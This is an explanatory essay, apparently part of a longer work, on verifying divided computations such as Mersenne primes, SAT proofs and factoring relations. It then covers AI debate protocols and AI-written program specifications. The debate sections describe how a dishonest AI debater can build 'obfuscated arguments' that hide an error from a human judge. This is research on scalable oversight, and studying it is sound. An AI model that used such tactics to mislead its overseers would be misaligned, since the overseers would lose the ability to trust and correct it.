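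Confirming that one Mersenne number is prime takes GIMPS less work than confirming that it has missed no smaller Mersenne primes. On 11 October 2024, a test on a graphics processor in Dublin indicated that 2^136,279,841 − 1 was probably prime, and by 19 October GIMPS had confirmed it with several programs on different hardware. Such a confirmation requires full reruns, which are much more work than multiplying two factors, but only one number has to be rerun. To call 2^77,232,917 − 1 the 50th Mersenne prime, volunteers had to double-check every smaller candidate. They finished in September 2025, more than seven years after its discovery.

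GIMPS has since found a way to check results with less computation. In 2018 it adopted a different first test, with a built-in check devised by Robert Gerbicz that catches nearly all hardware errors. The check did not rule out program errors or forged results, so GIMPS continued to double-check. In 2020 it added a method from the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak, in which the volunteer's computer produces a proof file showing that it did the calculation correctly. GIMPS describes the proof as impossible to fake, and checking it takes less than 0.5% of the work of a rerun.

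One drawback for volunteers is the amount of data they must send. According to GIMPS, a test with a proof sends back several hundred megabytes, while most kinds of GIMPS work send back only a few bytes. The method also doesn't help with old results, because a computer has to produce the proof as it does the calculation. When GIMPS stopped handing out new Lucas–Lehmer tests in April 2021, it still had several years of double-checks to work through. Such certificates can also help with other divided tasks, and an organiser who expects to need them should ask for them before the work starts.

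### Planting known answers

An organiser who lacks the resources to repeat the search, and has no proof method, can at least find out which workers are skipping their work. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) studied paid participants, who have a reason to claim credit for work they haven't done. This fraud is tempting in a search divided into ranges, because a worker who reports finding nothing is usually right, even without having searched.

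Their idea applies to searches in which each worker calculates a function f for every candidate in a range, looking for one that gives a target value. The function has to be easy to calculate and very hard to reverse, like the functions websites use to store passwords. Before handing out a range, the organiser secretly picks a few candidates from it, calculates f for each, and adds the results to the list of targets. The worker has to report every candidate that matches any target. The organiser can immediately check that the report includes the secretly picked candidates, and the worker can't tell the planted targets from the real one.

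If the organiser plants m answers at random, a worker who tries only a share q of the range finds them all with a probability of about q^m. With ten planted answers, a worker who does half the range has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected. One who does 90% goes undetected about 35% of the time, and one who does 99% about 90% of the time. So planted answers can give good evidence that a worker did most of the range, but very little evidence that they did all of it. That may be enough for someone hoping to find a solution, because a worker who skips 1% of a range would miss a solution in it only 1% of the time, but it is not enough to prove that the range is empty.

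The organiser also has to hide how many answers are in the range. A worker with eleven targets who has found ten can guess that the last one is the real target and probably lies in somebody else's range. On average, the last of the ten planted answers turns up about 91% of the way through the range, so the worker could stop there and skip the remaining 9%. Varying the number of planted answers, and adding targets that no candidate in the range matches, makes this guess much less reliable.

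Planted answers must also look like real ones. The organiser can't plant a new factor of 8,051, but could ask the three workers to try their primes on a second number as well, without saying which number matters. The number 17,507 would work because it equals 7 × 41 × 61, with one factor in each range. A worker who did no divisions would fail to report the planted factor. But the third worker could find 61, make the mistake at 83, and still pass. Planted answers are much better at exposing people who skip large parts of the work than at catching a single mistake.

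### Proving that a range is empty

Sometimes a worker that finds nothing can attach a proof to its report, but the proof may be enormous. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a $100 prize for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is impossible, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

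Both halves of that result are satisfiability problems of the kind that Cook studied. Each number gets a true-or-false variable for its colour, and each triple adds two conditions, that its numbers are not all red and not all blue. Heule and colleagues used a method called cube-and-conquer, in which one program divides the problem and another solves the parts. A "cube" is a list of choices fixed in advance, such as making 3 red and 5 blue, and its subtask is to look for a colouring that agrees with them. They made a million cubes, each fixing between 12 and 49 choices, and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

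For 7,825, the solver had to show that none of the million subtasks had a solution. For each, it wrote a refutation, a series of small steps ending in a contradiction, which a simpler program can check. A further proof had to show that the cubes together covered every possible colouring, because nobody could spot a gap by looking at a million lists of up to 49 choices, as anyone can with the ranges for the primes up to 89.

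| | Numbers up to 7,824 | Numbers up to 7,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A colouring exists | No colouring exists |
| Evidence | One colour for each number | A million refutations and a proof that the cubes cover everything |
| Size | Less than 1 kilobyte | Almost 200 terabytes |
| Time to check | About a second | About 16,000 processor-hours |

The proof is roughly 200 billion times as large as the colouring, which needs only one bit per number. Even compressed, it takes up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently, so Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of instructions for dividing the problem. Anyone can use these to regenerate the refutations in about 13,000 processor-hours, before the 16,000 hours of checking.

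Checking an average refutation took 61 seconds, while the solver had needed 48 seconds to find it, plus 79 seconds to split the subtask further to make it manageable. The overseer of such a search therefore saves little work by checking the proof instead of repeating the search. But as with a certifying program, the overseer no longer has to trust a complicated solver.

The short explanation of why 7,825 fails still depends on the exhaustive search. 7,825 forms one triple with 5,180 and 5,865 and another with 625 and 7,800. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour and 625 and 7,800 share the other, so 7,825 can't take either. Anyone can check the two triples on a calculator, but Heule and colleagues needed a computer to establish that every valid colouring gives the pairs opposite colours.

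The undivided question about 7,825 already had an answer that was hard to check, so division did not cause the 200 terabytes. The case of 7,824 is closer to 8,051, because the whole task has an easy check. When Heule and colleagues divided that problem into a million subtasks, only one subtask contained a colouring. If the solver had failed on that subtask and reported nothing, all million reports would have been empty and the theorem would have been off by one. Requiring a refutation would have exposed the mistake, because a subtask that has a solution has no valid refutation.

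### Dividing factoring so that every part can be checked

Factoring can be divided much better than by range. *Factoring by electronic mail*, by Lenstra and Manasse, describes how they factored large numbers in the late 1980s with two methods. Computers at a research centre of the manufacturer DEC first used the elliptic curve method, in which each machine makes independent attempts to find a factor. A failed attempt doesn't help the rest of the work or prove that there is no small factor. (Trial division, as in the 8,051 example, does prove that there is none, if the worker does it correctly.) If all the attempts failed, the centre's computers switched to the quadratic sieve, and they were joined by volunteers elsewhere who had received the program by electronic mail. All these machines looked for pieces of information called relations and sent them to a central site, which could derive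 the factors once it had enough.

Two relations are enough to factor 8,051. One worker finds that 155² is 128 less than 3 × 8,051, and that 128 is a product of small primes, 2^7. Another finds that 269² is 98 less than 9 × 8,051, and that 98 = 2 × 7². The organiser can check each claim with a little arithmetic, even though neither worker has found a factor.

Neither 128 nor 98 is a square. Their product is, because it equals 12,544, or 112². So (155 × 269)² and 112² differ by a multiple of 8,051. Since 155 × 269 leaves a remainder of 1,440 when divided by 8,051, the organiser can use 1,440 instead, and

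1,440² − 112² = (1,440 − 112) × (1,440 + 112) = 1,328 × 1,552

must also be a multiple of 8,051. The largest number that divides both 1,328 and 8,051 is 83, and the largest that divides both 1,552 and 8,051 is 97. The organiser finishes, as before, by multiplying 83 by 97.

Larger numbers need many more relations, and the organiser has to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that the product is a square. The number field sieve, the method behind recent factoring records, uses a more complicated relation. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) explain that each relation comes from a pair of whole numbers, a and b. Two formulas turn the pair into two larger integers, which must both break down completely into primes below a set limit. Factoring the 240-digit number RSA-240 took about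 1,000 core-years in all, and finding such pairs was the most time-consuming part. A record of this size typically needs billions of relations. To check a relation, a computer only has to work out the two integers from a and b and confirm that the listed primes multiply to give them.

In the same 1996 message, Duvos contrasted factoring projects with key searches. The organisers of a factoring project can easily verify the relations and discard bad ones as they count them, but the organisers of a key search can't easily verify that a volunteer has searched a range of keys. Another reply in the thread, which was about the newly finished factorization of RSA-130, added that the project had checked each relation before accepting it.

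Wrongly reporting an area as empty also does little harm in the sieve. A worker who overlooks half the relations in an area slows the project down, but the organiser can collect others elsewhere, because the method needs enough relations, not all of them. Nobody has to prove that an area contains none. If the organiser counts only valid relations, a lazy worker can't claim credit for an empty area either. In the search by range, one mistake at 83 lost the answer, because it couldn't be found anywhere else.

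Dividing the work on 8,051 into ranges of primes replaces the easy check with reports that take as long to confirm as to produce. If the workers collect relations instead, each contribution is easy to check, and so is the final answer, by multiplication. The number and the final check are the same in both cases, so the loss depends on how the organiser divides the task.

Volunteers can collect relations, but they can't take over the large step that follows in small checkable pieces. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe the 1994 factorization of RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve. About 600 contributors helped collect more than 8.4 million relations over some 220 days. Finding the right combinations then took 45 hours on one large parallel computer, and a single wrong bit could have made the whole calculation worthless. The team guarded against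 this by planting 268 combinations that the computer should find at known points. It found all of them on time, along with 205 real ones. The first three real combinations gave only 1 and the number itself as factors, and the fourth gave the two primes.

Not every search can be divided this way. The sieve works because relations can be multiplied together to reveal the factors, even though no single relation reveals them. When someone tries every possible encryption key, a wrong key usually gives no clue to the right one, so there are no partial results to collect. The organiser has to divide the search into ranges and choose between repeating them, planting answers in them, and obtaining proofs that they are empty.

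## Dividing a disputed question in a debate

In a debate between AI systems, one of the systems decides how to divide the question, whereas in a divided search the organiser decides. That system may choose a division that hides a mistake. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to judge directly. Two systems argue about whether an answer is right. The first divides its claim into subclaims that together imply it, the second disputes one of them, and the first divides that subclaim in turn. After enough rounds, they disagree about something small enough for a human judge to decide, and the system that is right about it wins.

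*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version doesn't match it. The judge only has to look up the version, and never reads the rest of the change.

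Debate looked especially promising for claims that have no witness, such as a report that a range contains no factor. If the report is false, the opponent can name the half of the range that contains the factor, then do the same with that half until only one candidate is left for the judge to try. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, with enough rounds, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes both NP and the opposite questions (coNP). But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the half that contains the factor.

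### An error that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor in the ranges 2–29, 31–59 and 61–89. The honest debater can try all 24 primes up to 89, find that 83 divides 8,051, and dispute the third range. With a much larger number, the honest debater may know that the claim is false but be unable to find a factor.

This can happen because of Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if n is an odd prime, 2^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. A computer can find this remainder by starting from 2 and using 12 squarings and 8 doublings, keeping only the remainder after each step, instead of multiplying 8,050 twos. The result doesn't show which range contains the factor.

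This is the Fermat test, and some composite numbers pass it, such as 341, which is 11 × 31. The Miller–Rabin test catches such numbers by also checking the squarings along the way. In the calculation for 341, the computer reaches 32, whose square, 1,024, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. If 341 were prime, only a remainder of 1 or 340 could have a square that leaves 1, so 341 is composite. The test can also start from numbers other than 2. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible starting values fail to show that it is composite. After 20 random starting values, the chance of missing a composite number is less than one in a trillion.

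*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) applies this to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can show with about 2,000 squarings that it is composite, but nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and picks a number X so that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side. The debater then argues that there is no prime factor below X and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048.

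Both debaters know that one of the two subclaims is false, because the number is composite, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could factor the number, because the smaller factor is below 2^1,024 and about 1,024 correct choices would narrow the range to a single candidate. If it guesses, it will almost certainly choose wrong at least once, and the debate will end at a candidate that doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge will confirm this with one division, and the dishonest debater will win.

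This is an *obfuscated argument*, one known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate. The dishonest debater needs no special knowledge to make one, because it can split the candidate factors of RSA-2048 into groups without knowing which groups contain the real factors.

The honest debater can make its own argument that a certain lemma is true and implies that the primality test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater can then copy the honest one's reply and say that one of these steps is wrong but it doesn't know which. If the judge picks steps to check, the ones from the honest argument will always be correct, but so will almost all the ones from the dishonest argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding the error.

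### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments in debates where people argued about physics questions before human judges. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debate. The organisers had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, they let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, to stop debaters changing what they meant by a word halfway through. None of the new rules stopped a debater from building a long argument in which the mistake could be almost anywhere. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

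They describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. A small piece of logic shows how this spreads the error out. Let F be a false claim and A any statement with an even chance of being true. Then exactly one of these is false:

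A;

A implies F.

The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can divide each claim again. To divide a claim C, the debater picks a new statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, then argues that B implies C, and that if B implies C, then C is true. If C is true, both parts are true, and if C is false, exactly one part is false. Ten rounds of division produce 1,024 claims. Only one is false, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being that one.

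A judge would be suspicious if B had nothing to do with the subject, so in a real debate the subclaims also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. This seems to have been possible in the physics debates because honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. On the individual claims at the ends of the arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether to be roughly 100% or 96% confident. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The judge has to be this sure because small doubts add up. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are, and this falls to 29%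 if each has a 96% chance.

There is still little evidence about how common this is. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on overseeing AI systems had been too small in various ways to detect the problem.

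Later experiments include *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which takes account of what judges believed before each debate, so that debate doesn't get credit for what they already knew. An average improvement wouldn't rule out obfuscated arguments, though, because a dishonest debater might need them only for some questions. Barnes recommended asking whether debate leads to the correct answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats some other method by a statistically significant margin.

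### When the judge can test the whole claim

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA-2048 example itself to defeat debate. The honest and dishonest arguments look very different, and the honest debater could point out that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is almost no evidence that none exists. The rules could also ban arguments that divide a range of candidate factors.

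One reader asked why the judge couldn't check everything the honest debater said. For this question the judge can, because a computer can run the Fermat test on RSA-2048 in well under a second, and the proof that a prime can't fail the test fits on a page. By following the dishonest debater's division, the judge gave up this easy check of the whole answer for a search that nobody can finish.

In the physics debates there was no such test. An expert may know that an answer is wrong from having solved hundreds of similar problems, but the judge has no way to run that experience as a check. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could defend with an argument whose every step a layperson can verify. An AI system might likewise learn to translate from a language by reading huge amounts of it, and know that a translation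 is right without having any such argument to offer. (If neither debater knows the answer, nobody should expect a debate to reveal it. Debate is supposed to bring out what the systems already know.)

Another way to defeat an obfuscated argument is to make the debater write it out in full. The opponent reads every step and points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. In the claim about 8,051, the dishonest debater would have to give a remainder for each of the 24 divisions, and the opponent could redo the divisions to find the false remainder. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked out the theory of this kind of debate in 2024. Such a debate saves the judge time, but the debaters have to go through the whole argument, and they could never finish listing the candidate factors of RSA-2048.

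*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, suggests testing the dishonest debater on problems whose answers the opponent already knows. The opponent multiplies two large primes that it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether the product has a factor in some interval. Since the opponent knows the factors, it can expose a false answer and so show that the debater can't tell which intervals are empty. But the copy might say that it doesn't know, and nobody has found a general way to prove that this counts against the original claim. For some problems, it is also too hard to create an example with a known answer. If the problem is to find an input for which a cryptographic function gives one particular output, the opponent would have to do the search itself.

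### Estimating the subclaims instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate gives the honest opponent an easier task than the original form of debate, in which it had to pick out the false subclaim. One system, the *prover*, answers the question and divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and either bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. The prover divides the chosen subclaim in the next round, and in the last round a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

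Suppose the prover divides the false claim that 8,051 is prime into 24 subclaims, one for each prime up to 89. The estimator knows from the Fermat test that 8,051 is composite, so it gives the main claim a probability of zero. It doesn't know the factor, so it assumes exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 1/24 chance of being that one. If the prover doesn't know the factor either, its best hope is to pick a subclaim at random and bet that the estimator's 23/24 probability that it's true is too low. The payoff is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimate. So the prover has a 23/24 chance of gaining 1/24 and a 1/24 chance of losing 23/24, and on average it gains nothing.

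The estimator also has to be consistent between rounds. It can't just assign each subclaim a probability of 23/24, because if the subclaims were independent, there would be a 36% chance that all of them were true, which contradicts its estimate of zero for the main claim. It therefore gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random, works out whether the main claim would be true in that case, and compares the result with the earlier estimate. The prover benefits from an inconsistency only if it predicted the direction.

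If the questions continue for d rounds of division, the prover's total payoff has three parts:

- an initial payoff of r^(d + 1) if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability;
- in each round of division, r^k times the inconsistency it bet on, where k counts down from d to 1;
- in the last round, the full difference between the judge's decision and the estimate, if it bet in the right direction.

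Here r is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on. An estimator that lies early must either start telling the truth, and so contradict itself, or disagree with the judge at the end. If the division is suitable, an honest prover then wins more than it lost before.

The division is suitable if it is *stable*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a division ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for every ε, answers to the subclaims that each have at most an ε chance of being wrong lead to a conclusion with at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. They set r = 1/ρ.

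Suppose 66 of 99 published studies support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, or about 26%, so ρ is just under 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one mistake is enough, and ρ is 50. The claim that none of 24 primes divides a number is also fragile. One mistake overturns it, and each subclaim needs only a 1 in 24 chance of being that mistake, so ρ is 24.

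Dividing a question this way can put an honest prover at a disadvantage. The number 8,053 is prime, and an honest prover might defend this claim with the same 24 divisions. If the protocol assumes a ρ of 4 and the estimator falsely gives 8,053 no chance of being prime, the prover loses the initial payoff of 1/16. The estimator again says that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover knows that all of them are true but can win back only 1/24 in the last round, so the estimator gains by lying. With a ρ of 24, the estimator would not gain by lying, but an honest prover would receive only 1/576, and it would take far more debates in training to detect the difference between honest and dishonest answers.

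The corrected paper of July 2026 proves two results about this protocol. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If it knows the right answers to all the subclaims and its division is ρ-stable, it can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), whatever the estimator does. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

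P(correct) / ρ^(d + 1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can make smaller by using more computing power. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore expect at most 70% of the honest payoff, plus η. This holds even if its divisions are unstable and its subclaims are impossible to answer.

For this, the estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. The proof that such an estimator exists starts with equal probabilities and corrects them slightly whenever the prover could exploit their errors. After a limited number of corrections, the prover has no way left to do so. The resulting estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, provided that each round has few subclaims, because the computing power needed rises exponentially with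 their number. Nobody could build an estimator this way, since each correction uses the true answers, so training would have to find one by other means.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the chance that each subclaim is true given the answers to others, while the correct definition uses the chance that each is true on its own. The two chances can be very different. The estimator for 8,051 gives each subclaim a 23/24 chance of being true, but if the other 23 are true, the last one's chance is zero. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors.

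Requiring stability excludes many honest arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 version of the protocol, Barnes wrote that it did not solve the examples in her original post, because she had always seen the problem as telling fragile honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can reject both to avoid being fooled, without telling them apart. The corrected version also rejects unstable arguments, including any proof in which every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and save the estimates for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

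The results also assume the two systems have similar knowledge. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that a stronger prover might steer through an argument in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. The results also concern only the answer to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the right verdict while the transcript also conveys other, unchecked information or leads the judge to interpret the evidence in a way the debater chose.

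### A simpler protocol, and a limit

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues replaced the betting with a simpler procedure in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The first debater divides its claim and says which subclaims are true. The second debater then calculates ρ for that division. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge decides the last one.

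If fewer than half of 99 studies support the drug but the first debater claims that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, so a random pick among them has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If that chance is at least 1/ρ in each round, a debate of d rounds catches a false claim with a chance of at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 300 debates would catch the false claim 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims in every round, checking everything would take nearly a million judgments.

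The second debater only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. It doesn't need to know, or even estimate, which ones are false. This removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee now applies to each question instead of to an average over many. Each debater also does best by being honest whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's best strategy could depend in a complicated way on the prover's, which is harder to train for.

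The new protocol covers the same arguments as before, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every division in an argument has a ρ of at least some value, any reliable method of checking it that treats the judge as a black box, and so can only ask it questions, needs a number of judgments proportional to ρ^d. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion informally in 2020, when they suggested trusting an argument only if a random search through it would probably find a flaw if there were one.

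For the claim that none of 24 primes divides 8,051, the bound is proportional to 24, so no debate can save much work compared with repeating the divisions. The Fermat test avoids this bound because it doesn't check the 24 subclaims, relying instead on a fact about prime numbers that isn't used when the claim is divided into candidates. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a comparable shortcut for human judgment, because finding one would more or less require reading the code that the judgment runs on.

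## Dividing a program into functions that each need a specification

When someone divides a program into functions, people may disagree about what each function should return. In a search for factors, the organiser knows exactly what would make a report on each range correct, even if checking the report takes as long as producing it.

Suppose an overseer wants a program that finds the most frequent word in a text. They write a test that runs it on "Re-do re-do redo" and expects the answer "re-do". To write this test, they only have to know which answer they want. A programmer or an AI system then divides the program into three functions. The *splitter* turns the text into a list of words, the *counter* makes a table of how often each word occurs, and the *selector* returns the word with the highest count.

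To test the splitter alone, the overseer has to write down the list it should return, which means deciding how it should treat hyphens and capitals. The table shows the list and the program's final answer for each choice.

| | Change capitals to lower case | Keep capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hyphens | re-do, re-do, redo: "re-do" | Re-do, re-do, redo: three-way tie |
| Delete hyphens | redo, redo, redo: "redo" | Redo, redo, redo: "redo" |
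| Split words at hyphens | re, do, re, do, redo: "re" and "do" tie | Re, do, re, do, redo: "do" |

A search engine might delete hyphens so that someone looking for "redo" also finds "re-do", while a publisher studying spelling would keep them. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different final answers.

The test of the whole program settles the answer for this text and leaves the functions free to reach it in different ways. The splitter could change "Re-do" to "re-do", or it could leave the capital for the counter to ignore. A test that requires the splitter to return lower-case words would reject a splitter that works perfectly well with that second kind of counter. (One test of the whole program still proves little, since a program that always returned "re-do" would pass it.)

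### What can go wrong with a part's specification

Sometimes a part has no specification. A customer who asks for the most frequent word may never have thought about hyphens, and may not care how the splitter treats them as long as the final answers look right. Somebody has to decide how hyphens should be treated before anyone can test the splitter.

If the overseer does write a specification, it may be wrong. Suppose they specify that the splitter should delete hyphens, without noticing how this affects the final answer. A programmer can write a splitter that does this, and a verifier can prove that it always does, but the program will return the wrong answer, "redo". Testing the whole program reveals the mistake, but no test of the splitter against its specification can.

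A specification can also be too weak or too strong. "Returns a list of words from the text" is too weak for the splitter, because a function that returned only the first word would meet it. "Returns the word that occurs more often than every other word" is too strong for the selector, because no function can meet it for the text "cat dog", where each word occurs once.

Finally, the program may fail even if every function meets its specification. Suppose one person specifies a splitter that keeps capitals, and another specifies a counter that is meant for lower-case words and treats "Re-do" and "re-do" as different. Both functions pass their own tests, but together they produce a three-way tie for "Re-do re-do redo", and the selector may return any of the three words. The overseer has to compare the two specifications or run the functions together to find this mistake.

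### Preconditions, postconditions and assumptions

Programmers can write down what each function needs and what it promises. As Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, explain, a *precondition* describes the situations in which it is valid to run a piece of code, and a *postcondition* describes the results it may produce. The usual notation is

{P} f {Q},

which means that if f starts in a situation where P holds, then Q holds whenever f finishes. The two conditions together form the function's *contract*. The word-count program could have these contracts:

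| Function | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter | The text contains at least one word | The list contains every word of the text, in lower case and with its hyphens |
| Counter | The list isn't empty, and every word in it is in lower case | The table gives the number of times each word occurs, ignoring capitals |
| Selector | The table isn't empty | The result is in the table, and no other word has a higher count |

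A verifier first checks each function against its own contract. It then checks that the splitter's postcondition implies the counter's precondition, and that the counter's postcondition implies the selector's precondition. Someone also has to show that the three postconditions together give the result the overseer wanted. In the inequality that states when dividing a task makes checking less work, these last checks count toward c, the work of showing that correct parts make a correct whole.

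The contracts take more work than the single test, but a proof based on them covers every text with at least one word. They also save work later. If a programmer writes a faster splitter, the verifier only has to check the new splitter against the old contract, and the proofs about the counter and selector still hold.

Leaving one guarantee out of a function's specification can make the proof fail even if the program is correct. If the splitter returns lower-case words but its postcondition omits this guarantee, the verifier can't establish the counter's precondition. Li and Song note that a failed proof may mean that the code is wrong or that the specification lacks an assumption or guarantee. The overseer then has to find out which of these caused the failure.

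The counter gives correct results only if the splitter provides lower-case words. This is common, according to Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000), in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*, who point out that a component often fails its requirements unless it is in the right context. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by checking each component separately under an assumption about the components around it. In its simplest form, the argument for two components is:

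- M1 has property P whenever assumption A holds;
- M2 guarantees A;
- therefore M1 and M2 together have property P.

Here M1 is the counter, P is that the counter ignores capitals when counting, M2 is the splitter, and A is that every word is in lower case. A has to be enough for the counter to satisfy P, and the splitter has to be able to guarantee it. "Every word contains only the letters a to z" would be enough for the counter, but a splitter that keeps hyphens can't guarantee it. "No word is blank" is easy for the splitter to guarantee but doesn't help the counter.

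The word-count functions run one after another, so each assumption only has to describe a finished list or table. When components run at the same time and react to each other, an assumption may have to describe a long exchange of messages. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani tried the method on large verification problems and found that its success depended critically on building suitable simplified descriptions of the components (*You assume, we guarantee*, 1998).

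### How well AI systems write specifications

If an AI system could write the specifications for all the functions, dividing a program would take the overseer much less work. To find out whether division itself helps or hurts, researchers have to check the same program both whole and in parts. Several studies address the narrower question of whether an AI model can write a specification that a verifier accepts.

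*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) used the FormalBench benchmark to test whether models could add formal specifications to 700 small Java programs. The programs were already correct, so a failed proof meant that the specification was false, badly written or not detailed enough for the verifier. With a plain request, the best models succeeded about 10% of the time. The highest rate with any prompting method was 16.6%, for DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that takes the model through easier subproblems first.

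The models had the most trouble with loops, succeeding on fewer than 10% of programs that contained them. To verify a loop, the model usually has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For the counter, the invariant could be that after i passes, the table holds the correct counts for the first i words. Even when a model had specified a program successfully, it failed on between 27% and 39% of rewritten versions that behaved identically, such as ones with renamed variables.

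Le-Cong and colleagues distinguish *consistency*, meaning that everything in the specification is true of the program, from *completeness*, meaning that the specification covers everything the program does. A verifier checks only consistency, so it would accept "returns a list" as a postcondition for the splitter. To estimate completeness, they planted faults in the programs and counted how many violated the specification. The specifications that verified usually caught more than three-quarters of the faults, so the models' main difficulty was writing specifications that would verify at all.

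VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory each function may use, and its specifications are often longer than the code. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a 16-line function that adds an item to the end of a list needs 34 lines of additional specification to verify. The study's 60 C programs averaged 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification.

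They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to complete the specifications of the 303 functions in these programs. Each model received three versions of each function, with different amounts of the specification already written. Of the 2,727 results, 855 (31.4%) passed verification.

| What the model received with the code | Share verified |
|---|---|
| A description in ordinary language | 24.6% |
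| Formal preconditions and postconditions | 29.5% |
| Fuller conditions, including details needed for the proof | 39.9% |

Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and attributed 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory, rather than to misunderstanding the code. Better documentation or feedback from the verifier might help a lot.

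Even when a proof succeeds, it may prove less than the overseer asked for. When the models worked from ordinary language, they wrote conditions weaker than the intended ones for 114 of 909 functions (about 13%). When they started from formal conditions, they weakened only 2 of 1,818. The researchers also often disagreed about whether a formal condition matched the description. They had more than 275 conflicts over the ordinary-language versions and blamed these on ambiguity. The problem with the hyphens in "Re-do" therefore also arises outside invented examples, since people can disagree about what a description requires even when they have both the description and the code in front of them.

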